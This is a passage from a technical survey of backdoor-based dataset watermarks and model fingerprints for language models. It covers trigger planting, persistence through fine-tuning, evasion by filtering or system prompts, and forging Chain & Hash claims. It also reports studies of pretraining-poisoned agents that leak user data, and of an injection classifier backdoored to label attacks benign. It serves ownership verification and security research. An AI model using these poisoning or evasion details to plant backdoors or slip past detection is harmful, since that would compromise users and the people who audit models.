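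One experiment varied the number of planted rows in the recipe dataset to find the smallest number that worked with Gemma 2B. One or two rows produced no activations. Five were enough whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rows, given enough passes. Five rows in 100,000 is 0.005%, so on this dataset the number of marked rows mattered more than their share. Across datasets, more marked rows did not always mean faster learning. Gemma learned the trigger from 51 medical questions in one pass but needed two passes over SQuAD, which had 437 marked rows.

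A benchmark that leaks into a developer's training data will usually be a small part of it. Cheng and colleagues tried to imitate this by mixing 1,500 rows of a marked MMLU-Pro subset with 5,200 unmarked rows from Big-Bench-Hard. When they used eight triggers, all eight still activated in Qwen and Mistral, seven in Llama-3.1, six in Llama-2 and five in Gemma. Five activations out of eight have a false positive rate of 0.043%, so even Gemma's training on the marked data would have been detectable.

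This is a mild test of dilution, because the unmarked data was only three and a half times the size of the marked set. The researchers did not have the computing resources to try a mixture of 10 or 20 billion tokens. The lower counts may be due to the small number of rows per trigger rather than to dilution. If a tenth of the 1,500 rows carried a trigger, as in the main experiment, each of the eight triggers had fewer than 20 rows. In a separate test without added data, Cheng and colleagues merged MMLU-Pro subject areas into 21 sets of different sizes and found that smaller sets gave weaker evidence and usually worked better with fewer triggers.

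Among these experiments, only vTune's included a commercial system. Zhang and colleagues sent 1,500-row versions of the recipe and mathematics datasets to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and asked for three passes on each, using both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All four resulting models had an activation rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenAI provides the service as stated, but the result directly supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI trained these models on the planted rows.

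### A provider who trains on part of the data

A dishonest provider could save money by training on only a random part of the customer's file. Zhang and colleagues calculated the odds of passing the test this way but trained no models on partial datasets, so they did not measure how the activation rate falls as the provider uses less data. The five-row result on the recipe dataset suggests that a fairly small part would often be enough.

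The provider could also look for the planted rows and train mostly on those. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to search eleven marked datasets for suspicious patterns. It found the trigger and target phrase in only one, a set of 100 rows, ten of them marked. A simpler search, which ranks rows by how often their phrases recur in the dataset, sometimes worked better. With ten-word phrases, it reached a planted row after 0.5% of the recipe dataset and 0.5% of SQuAD, but only after 49% of MedQA. With three-word phrases, it had to go through nearly all of every dataset.

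Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider would not know which phrase length to use. But 0.5% is also the share of rows they planted, so on two of the five datasets the ten-word search came close to isolating the planted rows. A provider could try several lengths, which takes little compute compared with training a large model. The customer could make the search harder by using several triggers and target phrases, as DyePack does, but each would need enough rows of its own.

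### Hiding the target response

DyePack and vTune put the target response in the training data, where a developer may find it. A developer can also block a model from repeating its training text word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making a model learn a response that never appears in its training data.

Their method applies to pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and works in four steps:

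1. The dataset's owner draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens.
2. Using a model of their own, the owner computes the gradient for this pair, which gives the direction in which training on the pair would move the model's weights.
3. The owner searches for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction and adds only these texts to the dataset.
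4. A developer who trains on the dataset moves the new model's weights towards the secret response without ever having the response in the data.

The search is difficult because an owner can't change a word by a small amount. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore give every token a probability at each position in the text, adjust those probabilities gradually, and sample the final text from them.

The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of those tokens. The tester sends a model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model not trained on the planted texts has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of passing the check for each token. With four secret responses of five tokens each,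 the largest model's result had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵.

Planting the secret pair openly was still the most effective way to teach it. Hiding it also requires the owner to first train a model with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the suspect model. The two models can differ in size. For a suspect model with 135 million weights, texts made with a model of equal size gave a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁴, while texts made with the 1.4-billion-weight model gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The tester also needs the suspect model's 20 most likely tokens, which some paid interfaces have provided but a chat window does not.

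Developers who search their data for the secret response will find nothing, but they can easily find the planted texts, which are mostly gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated them all low quality, so a developer who filters web text for quality might remove the mark unknowingly. In a dispute, the false positive rate still holds, because it depends on the random draw of the response and not on how the model learned it. However, the owner might find the case harder to explain, since no training row contains the response.

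Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, marked a dataset with documents about "Heritage Pie", an invented dessert said to come from Argentina and contain pheasant, okra and papaya. A question about the pie acts as the trigger, and the invented detail is the target response. They picked each detail at random from a list of plausible alternatives so they could compare the model's loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, such as a pie from France.

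In a small model trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 such documents (less than 0.1% of the data) were enough for a statistically significant result. The effect weakened as the researchers increased the dataset towards a billion tokens without adding more marked documents. Varying the documents' wording also weakened the effect slightly, but made it harder for a filter to spot them as duplicates.

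Cui and colleagues ran two standard filters for duplicate text and a third they designed to find marks. The invented facts passed all three, while random strings and repeated passages each failed at least one. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) reports a less favourable comparison, in which a filter for repeated thirteen-word sequences caught the invented facts. How well such documents escape detection therefore depends on the filter and on how much their wording varies.

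Wu and Cao study how someone who contributed only a few passages to a huge dataset can detect whether a model was trained on them. They take one passage, reword its opening several times and give each version a different continuation. A model trained on these versions gives unusually varied continuations of the opening. The tester requests 60 continuations of the full opening and 60 of the opening without its last three words, then compares how much each group varies. In a dataset of 500,000 scientific abstracts, 16 added versions were enough for detection if the tester could also query the base model.

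Without the base model, they used 64 versions and compared the result with the results for 60 unmarked passages. They set the threshold at two standard deviations from the average. If the results are normally distributed, this would flag about one unmarked passage in twenty, a much weaker guarantee than DyePack's.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make the mark harder to notice by editing existing text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. They detect the mark in a model's generated text, without access to the model's probabilities and with a provable limit on false positives. They report p-values below 0.01 after fine-tuning across four base models and three datasets, and the method still worked when marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

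### Marks that have to survive further training

A developer who pretrains a model on marked text will normally then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Bouaziz and colleagues leave this later training to future work, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for RLHF and DPO.

Cui and colleagues also tested their mark after instruction tuning. They first trained OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, for one more pass on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. The model's loss on the planted fact was then 5.4 standard deviations below the average for altered versions of the fact. After instruction tuning on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was still 4.6 below. Asked about the pie, the tuned model gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, so a tester could detect the mark from its replies alone.

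These conditions favoured the mark. The invented documents came at the very end of pretraining, without trillions of later tokens to dilute them. The instruction tuning then taught the model to answer short factual questions, the kind the test uses. Safety training might affect the mark differently, but Cui and colleagues did not test it. Wu and Cao report that their mark also remains detectable after common kinds of post-training.

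Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but their measurements are also relevant to dataset marks because they followed a trigger through every stage of a model's training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then applied SFT, DPO on safety preferences and a final round of reinforcement learning, all with clean data. One trigger was a kind of text that users might type anyway, and the other was a rare string of symbols. For each prompt, they drew 32 replies and counted a success if at least one contained the target response.

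| Trigger (4-billion-weight model) | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Later training barely changed either figure. The success rate was low before SFT because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so this first stage of clean training made the trigger easier to detect. An owner who tests a model before instruction tuning could therefore miss a trigger that shows up afterwards.

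These percentages are higher than ordinary activation rates because each prompt got 32 attempts. An owner could also try each prompt repeatedly, and models trained without the planted text never gave the target response. The mark was weaker in smaller models. For the ordinary-text trigger, the final success rate was 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion.

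*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for a trigger planted during SFT: DPO on clean data in effect switched the backdoor off. Marking 2% of the SFT rows produced an activation rate above 90%. After DPO, a reward model's scores no longer distinguished a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to triggered prompts from its responses to prompts without the trigger.

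The stage of training at which the text was planted may explain part of the difference. Hu and colleagues spread about 100 million tokens of planted text throughout pretraining, before any clean post-training. But the two studies also used different target responses and measures of success. Neither result shows how DPO would affect a harmless fingerprint phrase, which preference data would not particularly train a model to avoid.

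The table below compares the designs by the share of the data that was planted, the access the tester needs, and the training done between planting and testing.

| Experiment | Planted share | Training on the marked data | What the tester needs | Further training before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, main tests | 10% of rows | Fine-tuning, one pass | Answers | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, mixed data | About 2% of rows | Fine-tuning, one pass | Answers | None |
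| Zhang and colleagues | About 0.5% of rows in most datasets | Fine-tuning, up to five passes | Replies | None |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Under 0.005% of tokens | Pretraining | The 20 most likely tokens | None |
| Cui and colleagues, 7-billion-weight model | 1,000 documents added to 100 million tokens | Continued pretraining, one pass | Replies | Instruction tuning on trivia questions |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of tokens | Pretraining, one pass | Replies, 32 per prompt | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
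| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 2% of rows | SFT | Replies, scored by a reward model | DPO |

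## Experiments that plant triggers in a model to mark its owner

Unlike a dataset's owner, a model's publisher can check that the backdoor works before anyone else uses the model. After release, the publisher can no longer be sure that it will work, because users may fine-tune the model on data the publisher never sees, give it instructions that change how it talks, or offer it only through a paid interface.

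### Instructional Fingerprinting

Researchers who propose a new fingerprint usually compare it with the method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. Each of that method's ten triggers contains a different random string, called the secret. The secrets come from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names, and random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The training set also includes fifty ordinary examples, which keep the model from producing nonsense. Fingerprinting the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 took less than a minute on a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

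The researchers tried three ways of training the pairs into a model:

- **All weights.** The publisher fine-tunes the whole model. To test a suspect model, the publisher sends it the triggers and reads the replies.
- **Embeddings only.** The publisher changes only the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to process. The test is the same.
- **Adapter.** The publisher changes the embedding table and also trains a small extra component, the adapter, which it keeps private. For input tokens with embeddings E, the adapter outputs E + E·A·B, where A and B are thin matrices like those in LoRA.

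The adapter version needs a different test. The publisher combines the suspect model's embedding table with the remaining weights of its own published model, attaches the adapter, and sends the triggers to the assembled model. This requires access to the suspect model's weights. Without the adapter, the triggers have no effect, even in the publisher's released model.

### Fifty-one fine-tuned descendants

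The researchers fingerprinted eleven models with 6 to 13 billion weights, including several from the Llama family, Mistral 7B and Google's multilingual mT5. To imitate users, they then fine-tuned ten of the models on each of five instruction datasets and the eleventh, Vicuna, on a set of conversations. This produced 51 fine-tuned models. Each training run made three passes over 15,000 to 73,000 examples.

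Before this fine-tuning, the adapter version gave the target response to every trigger. The all-weights version also learned its triggers well, and the embeddings-only version learned them least well. The table shows the activation rates afterwards.

| What the publisher trained | What the tester needs | mT5 | The other ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Prompts and replies | 78% | 32–44% |
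| Embedding table only | Prompts and replies | 76% | 40–48% |
| Embedding table and private adapter | The suspect's embedding table | 100% | 100% |

The adapter's perfect score shows that an embedding table keeps traces of its origin through ordinary fine-tuning, but not that a backdoor in a working model survived. The assembled model takes only the embedding table from the suspect, so the test ignores whatever fine-tuning did to the other weights. If a user trains with LoRA on the attention layers, as many do, the embedding table doesn't change and the test cannot fail.

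### Why shorter triggers faded

The same experiment included simpler triggers from earlier backdoor research, trained by updating all the weights. After users fine-tuned the models, the activation rate for the rare token "cf" was 0% in ten models and 6% in mT5. The rate was still 14–30% for the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and 14–32% for the words "green idea nose".

The researchers suspect that these triggers are too short, especially since fine-tuning can change how the model represents their few tokens. A long random string, by contrast, almost never appears whole in users' data. Its individual tokens do appear there, so the trigger doesn't depend on tokens that fine-tuning never touches.

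One of their controls complicates this explanation. They trained some models on the word "FINGERPRINT" alone, without a secret, and 32–40% of the activations survived fine-tuning when they had planted the trigger by training all the weights. The full trigger did little better in the ten models other than mT5. The secret made a clear difference only with the adapter, where the word alone kept 52–78% of activations and the full trigger kept 100%. The models had also learned the simpler triggers poorly, so the low rates after fine-tuning are partly due to a failure to plant the trigger.

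The trigger's wording and the training method both mattered a great deal. The researchers rewrote the trigger as a conversation in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt the secret and adds the hint that it is a fingerprint message. They also trained the model to predict only the reply, whereas before it had learned to predict the whole text, including the random secret. They reason that memorising random text damages the model, and that fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite a rule that depends on the complete trigger.

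They tested this version on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Amber 7B, fine-tuning each on three datasets. The activation rate was 100% in eleven of the twelve fine-tuned models and 75% in the other, a version of Amber. When they repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, it was 100% in all twelve. These figures are more useful to a publisher who suspects a company of hiding a copy behind an interface, because the test needs only prompts and replies. Such a company may also make the model's replies vary at random, but at a typical setting, average activation rates were still between 87.5% and 100%. The drawback is that some similar but incorrect triggers also activate the fingerprint.

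### Claiming someone else's model

A publisher can add a fingerprint to a model that already has one. The researchers planted three fingerprints in Llama 2 7B, one after another, and all three still worked when checked with the adapter test. They compare this to the MIT licence for software, which lets people build on a program as long as they keep the original notice.

Verifying ownership with a private adapter also makes fraud possible. A dishonest company could take a rival's model, train a new adapter that makes the company's old triggers work on it, and claim that the rival had copied the company's model. Because the adapter is private, outsiders could not easily tell when it was made. *Instructional Fingerprinting* therefore proposes that publishers register their triggers and adapters with a trusted third party before release, but concedes that setting up a fair third party may be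 harder than the verification itself.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to replace the third party with cryptography. Their method, which they first published in 2024, works as follows:

1. The owner writes a list of questions, ten in the paper, and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
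2. For each question, the owner joins together the question, the whole list of questions and the whole list of replies, and computes a cryptographic hash of the result.
3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects one of the replies.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model to begin its answer to each question with the selected reply.

To claim a model, the owner discloses both lists. Anyone can then recompute the hashes, ask the suspect model the questions and count the matches. Two matches out of ten are enough. Because every hash includes the whole list, changing one question changes the required reply to every question.

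The hash does not identify the owner. If two parties each have a list of questions that works on the same model, Russinovich and colleagues would test both lists on the earliest public version. Suppose a company publishes a model, and someone else fine-tunes it and adds a second fingerprint. Both lists will work on the fine-tuned model, but only the company's will work on the original.

For an honest owner, the hash acts as a random draw, like the targets in DyePack. A clean model's answer has at most a 1/256 chance of matching the drawn reply, provided no reply on the list is the beginning of another. The chance of two or more matches in ten answers is then at most 0.067%. Russinovich and colleagues instead use a match rate of 1 in 1,000, based on their measurements of unmarked models, and get 0.0045%.

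They also argue that forging a fingerprint without fine-tuning the model is computationally infeasible, because the chance of guessing all k replies is (1/256)^k, or about one in 10²⁴ for ten questions. But the test requires only two matches, and a forger can try as often as they like. They could choose ten questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list, then reorder the list of replies and recompute the hashes until two of them match. This would take about 1,500 attempts on average, which a computer could make almost instantly. The forged list would also work on the earliest version of the model, so comparing versions would not expose it.

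The owner can prevent this by publishing a commitment to both lists before releasing the model. A higher threshold would also help, although it would make the test more likely to miss a copy whose fingerprints had faded.

### Changed system prompts

A company that runs a stolen model can change the model's replies without any training by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. If the company uses it to instruct the model to begin each answer with "ANSWER:", a test that checks for "Sure" at the start will fail.

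Russinovich and colleagues tested seven system prompts on three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-13B). The prompts included instructions to use a courteous or snarky tone, to talk like a pirate, and to refuse any question that was not about the weather. They measured "fingerprint strength", the probability that the model assigns to the expected reply. Fingerprints planted without preparation for system prompts failed in all three models under the pirate and weather instructions.

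To prevent this, they used GPT-4 to write many different system prompts and added them to the fingerprint examples, keeping the expected reply the same. They also placed a few random tokens around each question so that the model would learn to pick it out from the surrounding text. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, they included other examples that paired ordinary questions, including close variations on the fingerprint topics, with the original model's answers.

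Fingerprints that used strings of ten random tokens kept a strength above 99% under all seven system prompts. Those that used unusual but sensible questions, which are harder for a company to filter out, had an average strength of 82.8%. Russinovich and colleagues also calculated how many attempts an owner would need for a 99% chance of seeing two correct replies. Random strings needed one attempt. Sensible questions needed 1.7 on average and 21 in the worst case, which was Phi-3-mini with a system prompt to talk like a pirate.

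The conversational version of Instructional Fingerprinting worked well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no system prompt and with one that only called the model a helpful assistant. A system prompt asking for courteous answers reduced the fingerprint's strength to below 4%, and the other system prompts reduced it to below 0.01%. An owner who tested only with default settings would have missed this weakness.

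### Chain & Hash after fine-tuning

Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned two fingerprinted models for three passes over each dataset. They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca and then on 100,000 medical conversations. They trained the instruction-tuned version only on the medical conversations. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of two correct replies, so a lower number means a stronger fingerprint.

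| Model and further training | Type of question | No system prompt | Worst of seven system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, after Alpaca | Random strings | 1 | 2 |
| Base, after Alpaca | Sensible questions | 2 | 270 |
| Base, after Alpaca and medical data | Random strings | 2 | 6 |
| Base, after Alpaca and medical data | Sensible questions | 3 | 35 |
| Instruction-tuned, after medical data | Random strings | 25 | 8 |
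| Instruction-tuned, after medical data | Sensible questions | 1 | 2 |

An owner could still have proved ownership in every case. For the base model, the test allowed the owner to adjust the prompt format, because fine-tuning had changed the format the model used.

Russinovich and colleagues conclude that random strings withstand fine-tuning better than sensible questions. Their figures support this for the base model, but the reverse is true for the instruction-tuned one. With only two models and one or two datasets, it is hard to say which pattern is typical. The number of attempts also can't be converted into an activation rate, because one trigger that always works contributes differently from ten that work occasionally.

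### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

Both methods plant about ten triggers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) set out to plant thousands. They found that the number of triggers a model can hold depends largely on which responses are paired with them.

The triggers are ordinary English openings, each made by asking a language model for a sentence that starts with a common word and keeping sixteen tokens. Earlier schemes paired such openings with random responses, but the model assigns almost no probability to a random continuation, so learning it requires a large change to the weights. After 256 fingerprints of that kind, Llama-3.1-8B became noticeably worse at other tasks. Using random strings as triggers does less damage, but a company can easily filter them out.

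Nasery and colleagues choose a response that the model finds plausible but unlikely. They rank the possible next tokens by probability and set aside the top ones, called the nucleus, until their probabilities add up to at least 80%. They then pick the response at random from the next three tokens. Suppose a model gives its six most probable tokens probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 3%. The first three add up to 82% and are the nucleus, so the response is one of the other three. The researchers call this perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside the nucleus of a cell. The original model gave the chosen token an average probability of 1.4%.

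They also restrained the training by using text generated by the original model for a quarter of the data and, after every step, averaging the new weights with the original ones, which counted for 75% of the average. With these methods they planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes, and report no significant drop in its average score on six standard benchmarks. In three other models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, scores fell by about 5%.

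A plausible response makes each fingerprint weaker evidence. A clean model might favour the same continuation, and because the owner chooses among only three tokens, the guaranteed limit on a chance match is one in three. If an owner tests M fingerprints and requires m matches, where m is more than a third of M, the false positive rate is at most:

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

For 60 matches out of 100, this gives about 7 in 10 million. An owner can therefore reach the same confidence as with a few strong fingerprints, but only by testing many more fingerprints.

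### How many survived Alpaca

Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca for two passes, then counted the triggers for which the planted token was still the most likely reply. Over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived in Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison with 1,024 fingerprints shows what the choice of response and the restraints on training each contributed to survival.

| Response paired with an English sentence | Restrained training | Average benchmark score | Fingerprints that survived |
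|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but unlikely | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but unlikely | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The restraints protected the model's abilities but made the fingerprints easier to erase. They keep the weights close to their original values, so the model learns each response with a smaller margin over its usual answer. Fine-tuning mostly erased the fingerprints to which the marked model had previously given a lower probability.

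Planting more fingerprints also lowered the share that survived, but the total surviving still rose, from about 790 of 1,024 to more than 4,900 of 8,192. More Alpaca examples erased more fingerprints. A dataset of mathematical instructions erased fewer than Alpaca did, even though it was four times as large. Nasery and colleagues think this is because mathematical questions have less in common with the everyday English triggers.

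System prompts also made these fingerprints less reliable. In their own test, 99.2% of 1,024 fingerprints worked without a system prompt, but only 55.1% worked with one. After they included system prompts in the fingerprint training, 98.5% worked. Russinovich and colleagues found a steeper drop, from 100% to below 10%, when they asked a model with these fingerprints to talk like a pirate. An option in the published code raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then often ignored system prompts on normal questions as well.

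### Why an owner needs so many

Each test reveals the trigger to the company running the model. If that company logs its traffic, or the owner publishes the result as proof, other companies can block the trigger. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that a fingerprint may be useless after one test. An owner who has ten triggers and needs several per test would soon run out.

An owner may also want to give each licensed customer a differently marked copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked model to the customer who leaked it. Customers could defeat this by working together. If three of them run the same prompt through their copies and the answers differ, they have probably found a fingerprint, and they can refuse to answer or give the majority answer.

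Nasery and colleagues respond by putting each fingerprint in a random selection of the copies. Some fingerprints will then be in all three conspirators' copies, which will agree on the planted response and raise no suspicion. Each time a fingerprint works, the owner adds a point to every copy that was given it. The owner then accuses the holder of the copy with the most points. With 2,048 copies and three conspirators, a pool of just over 2,048 fingerprints, about 500 of them in each copy, almost always identified one of the conspirators.

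The number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the number of people colluding, but so does the computation they need, because they have to run all their copies on every question. Russinovich and colleagues propose a different arrangement in which every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. This requires N(N − 1) fingerprints for N copies, or about 4.2 million for 2,048.

### Later designs

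Several teams have tried to make fingerprints look more like normal conversation. In *ImF*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) hide an ownership message in the word choices of a natural-sounding answer, then write a question to match it. Their main aim was to resist suppression, in which the company running the model instructs it to avoid answers that look like fingerprints.

*CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. For example, a user might say that they dislike drinking water and then, in the next message, that they drank three bottles of it today. The model learns to give the target response to such contradictions but not to similar but consistent conversations. Because it learns a rule instead of a fixed phrase, an owner can write new triggers after an old one becomes public, though this would not help against someone who worked out the rule. Nasery and colleagues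 address the same problem by embedding many fingerprints.

Other designs edit the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it on example pairs. These include PREE (2025), EditMF and a July 2026 scheme based on code-mixing (switching between languages within a sentence).

### Comparing persistence

Persistence figures from different papers are hard to compare because each team uses its own datasets, learning rates and numbers of passes. Two studies, however, each tested several fingerprints under a single fine-tuning setup. Wu and colleagues trained 15 marked models on Alpaca with a high learning rate, while *CTCC* used LoRA and one pass over Alpaca. Both used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference training. The table shows activation rates for the three kinds of model that appear in both studies, though the exact versions of Mistral and Llama 3 differ. Only figures in the same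 row come from the same fine-tuning setup.

| Model | Further training on Alpaca | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | The team's own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | High learning rate | 100% | 100% | ImF: 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA, one pass | 0% | 0% | CTCC: 41% |
| Mistral 7B | High learning rate | 70% | 100% | ImF: 90% |
| Mistral 7B | LoRA, one pass | 100% | 0% | CTCC: 100% |
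| Llama 3 8B | High learning rate | 100% | 90% | ImF: 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA, one pass | 0% | 0% | CTCC: 100% |

Across all 15 of Wu and colleagues' models, the average activation rate after fine-tuning was 98% for Instructional Fingerprinting, 92% for ImF and 75% for Chain & Hash. Their new design, ImF, therefore did not improve on the oldest one. In the other study, CTCC persisted at least as well as the other two designs on all three models. On Llama 2, it did better after fine-tuning on two smaller datasets, with rates of 90.5% and 96.8%.

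*Instructional Fingerprinting* and *CTCC* report contradictory results for the older methods, and the amount of fine-tuning probably isn't the reason. After LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions, *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports an activation rate of 100%, while *CTCC* reports 0%.

A more likely explanation is that the teams planted the fingerprints differently. The experiments in *Instructional Fingerprinting* had already suggested that a trigger planted with LoRA is easier to erase than one trained into all the weights. Wu and colleagues found that the planting method can also determine whether a model learns the trigger at all. When they planted Chain & Hash in Qwen-2.5-7B, every trigger worked if they trained all the weights, but none worked if they used LoRA, even before any further training.

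## Measurements of what sets a trigger off, by wording and by model

An activation rate does not count false activations, in which a backdoored model gives the target response to a prompt without its trigger. A false positive is a different error, in which a clean model passes the owner's test. Both errors can occur together when one owner's trigger resembles another's, because a model trained on the first owner's data may then pass the second owner's test.

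### Trigger length

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) measured false activation for triggers of one to five words. The backdoor makes a tool-using model look up stored information about the user and send it to the attacker. Each trigger was a set of keywords that could appear anywhere in a request, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" for people who stream video. After training three models on 2,500 examples per trigger, they tested each trigger on 1,000 requests that contained it and 5,000 general requests from Alpaca. The table shows how often the general requests set off the backdoor.

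| Words in the trigger | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding a second word produced most of the improvement. Longer triggers also worked slightly more often when present, 94–97% of the time for one word and 98–99% for five. At a million such requests a day, a one-word trigger would produce about 10,000 accidental responses and a five-word trigger about 1,000, so users would be more likely to discover and report the shorter one.

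These figures do not show whether an incomplete set of keywords would also activate the backdoor, because general requests would rarely contain four of a trigger's five keywords.

### Changed case, surrounding text and swapped words

Li, Yi and colleagues (*From Construction to Injection*, 2025) tested how models respond to prompts that resemble a trigger without matching it, using fingerprints planted by knowledge editing, which adjusts selected weights to change a model's response to a particular prompt. They used three earlier editing methods (AlphaEdit, FPEdit and RLEdit) to plant ten short English triggers, such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER", in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with three to eight billion weights.

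The owner tests a model by sending the phrase alone and in capitals, so the researchers counted a target response to any other prompt as a false activation. They added the phrases to ordinary sentences, replaced one word of a phrase with a random word ("WHY IDENTIFIER"), and repeated each test in lower case. The table gives the average false activation rates for the three models.

| Prompt | AlphaEdit | FPEdit | RLEdit |
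|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one word replaced | 17.3% | 11.1% | 25.8% |
| Capitals, at the start of a sentence | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Capitals, in the middle | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Capitals, at the end | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| Lower case, one word replaced | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Lower case, at the start of a sentence | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Lower case, in the middle | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
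| Lower case, at the end | 6.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |

The high activation rates for capitalised phrases at the end of a sentence are only a mild problem for a claim of ownership, because the complete trigger was present. They mainly show that other text does not reliably prevent activation. Phrases with a wrong word are a bigger problem. Between a tenth and a quarter of them still produced the target response, so an activation does not show that the model learned the exact phrase. The much lower rates for lower-case phrases suggest that the capitals were a large part of what the models had learned to recognise.

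Li and colleagues propose triggers that mix languages, such as the Chinese word for "unique" followed by the Russian word for "identifier". Models with these triggers had no false activations in any of the eight tests. The test prompts still used the English phrases, so the result shows that an English translation does not activate the fingerprint, but not whether replacing the Russian word with another would.

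### Which part of the phrase the model learns

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined which part of a trigger a model comes to depend on. Lelle used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as INJECTION (an attempt to override an AI system's instructions) or BENIGN. To 546 ordinary examples, Lelle added injection prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were wrongly labeled BENIGN. RFCs are numbered documents on internet standards and practices.

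With 50 planted examples, the exact trigger produced the wrong label every time. References to other RFCs and sections did so 96% of the time, and an RFC number without a section 90% of the time. References to other standards, such as those of ISO and NIST, worked only 17% of the time, even when they included a section number. The model had learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number, so the specific number 8472, which an owner might think of as the secret, made almost no difference.

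The backdoor was weaker but more selective with fewer planted examples. With 20 examples, the exact trigger activated it 53% of the time, and other RFC references with a section activated it 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Adding planted examples to make a fingerprint more reliable may therefore also make it less specific.

Suppose two publishers mark their datasets with different RFC numbers but both choose BENIGN as the target. A model like this one, trained only on the first dataset, would also pass the second publisher's test. If each publisher instead draws its target at random from ten options, the model has only a one-in-ten chance of giving the response the second publisher expects, a rate DyePack's theorem already allows for.

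Lelle then trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same kind of data with 25 planted examples. Two of the three training runs produced a strong backdoor, but the models had learned a different part of the trigger.

| Text placed before the prompt | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B, two strongest runs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% and 90% |
| Another RFC number and section | 92% | 26% and 21% |
| Another standard with a section | 20% | 48% and 43% |
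| Laws and regulations | 3% | 48% and 45% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% and 19% |

In the two Llama models, "per" at the start of the prompt activated the backdoor. Phrases that began with "per" as a separate lower-case word worked 89–96% of the time, whatever followed it. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85–90% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with "per". The original trigger in capitals worked only 5–8% of the time. A tester who had learned from Qwen to check other RFC numbers would have missed most of the phrases that activate the backdoor in Llama.

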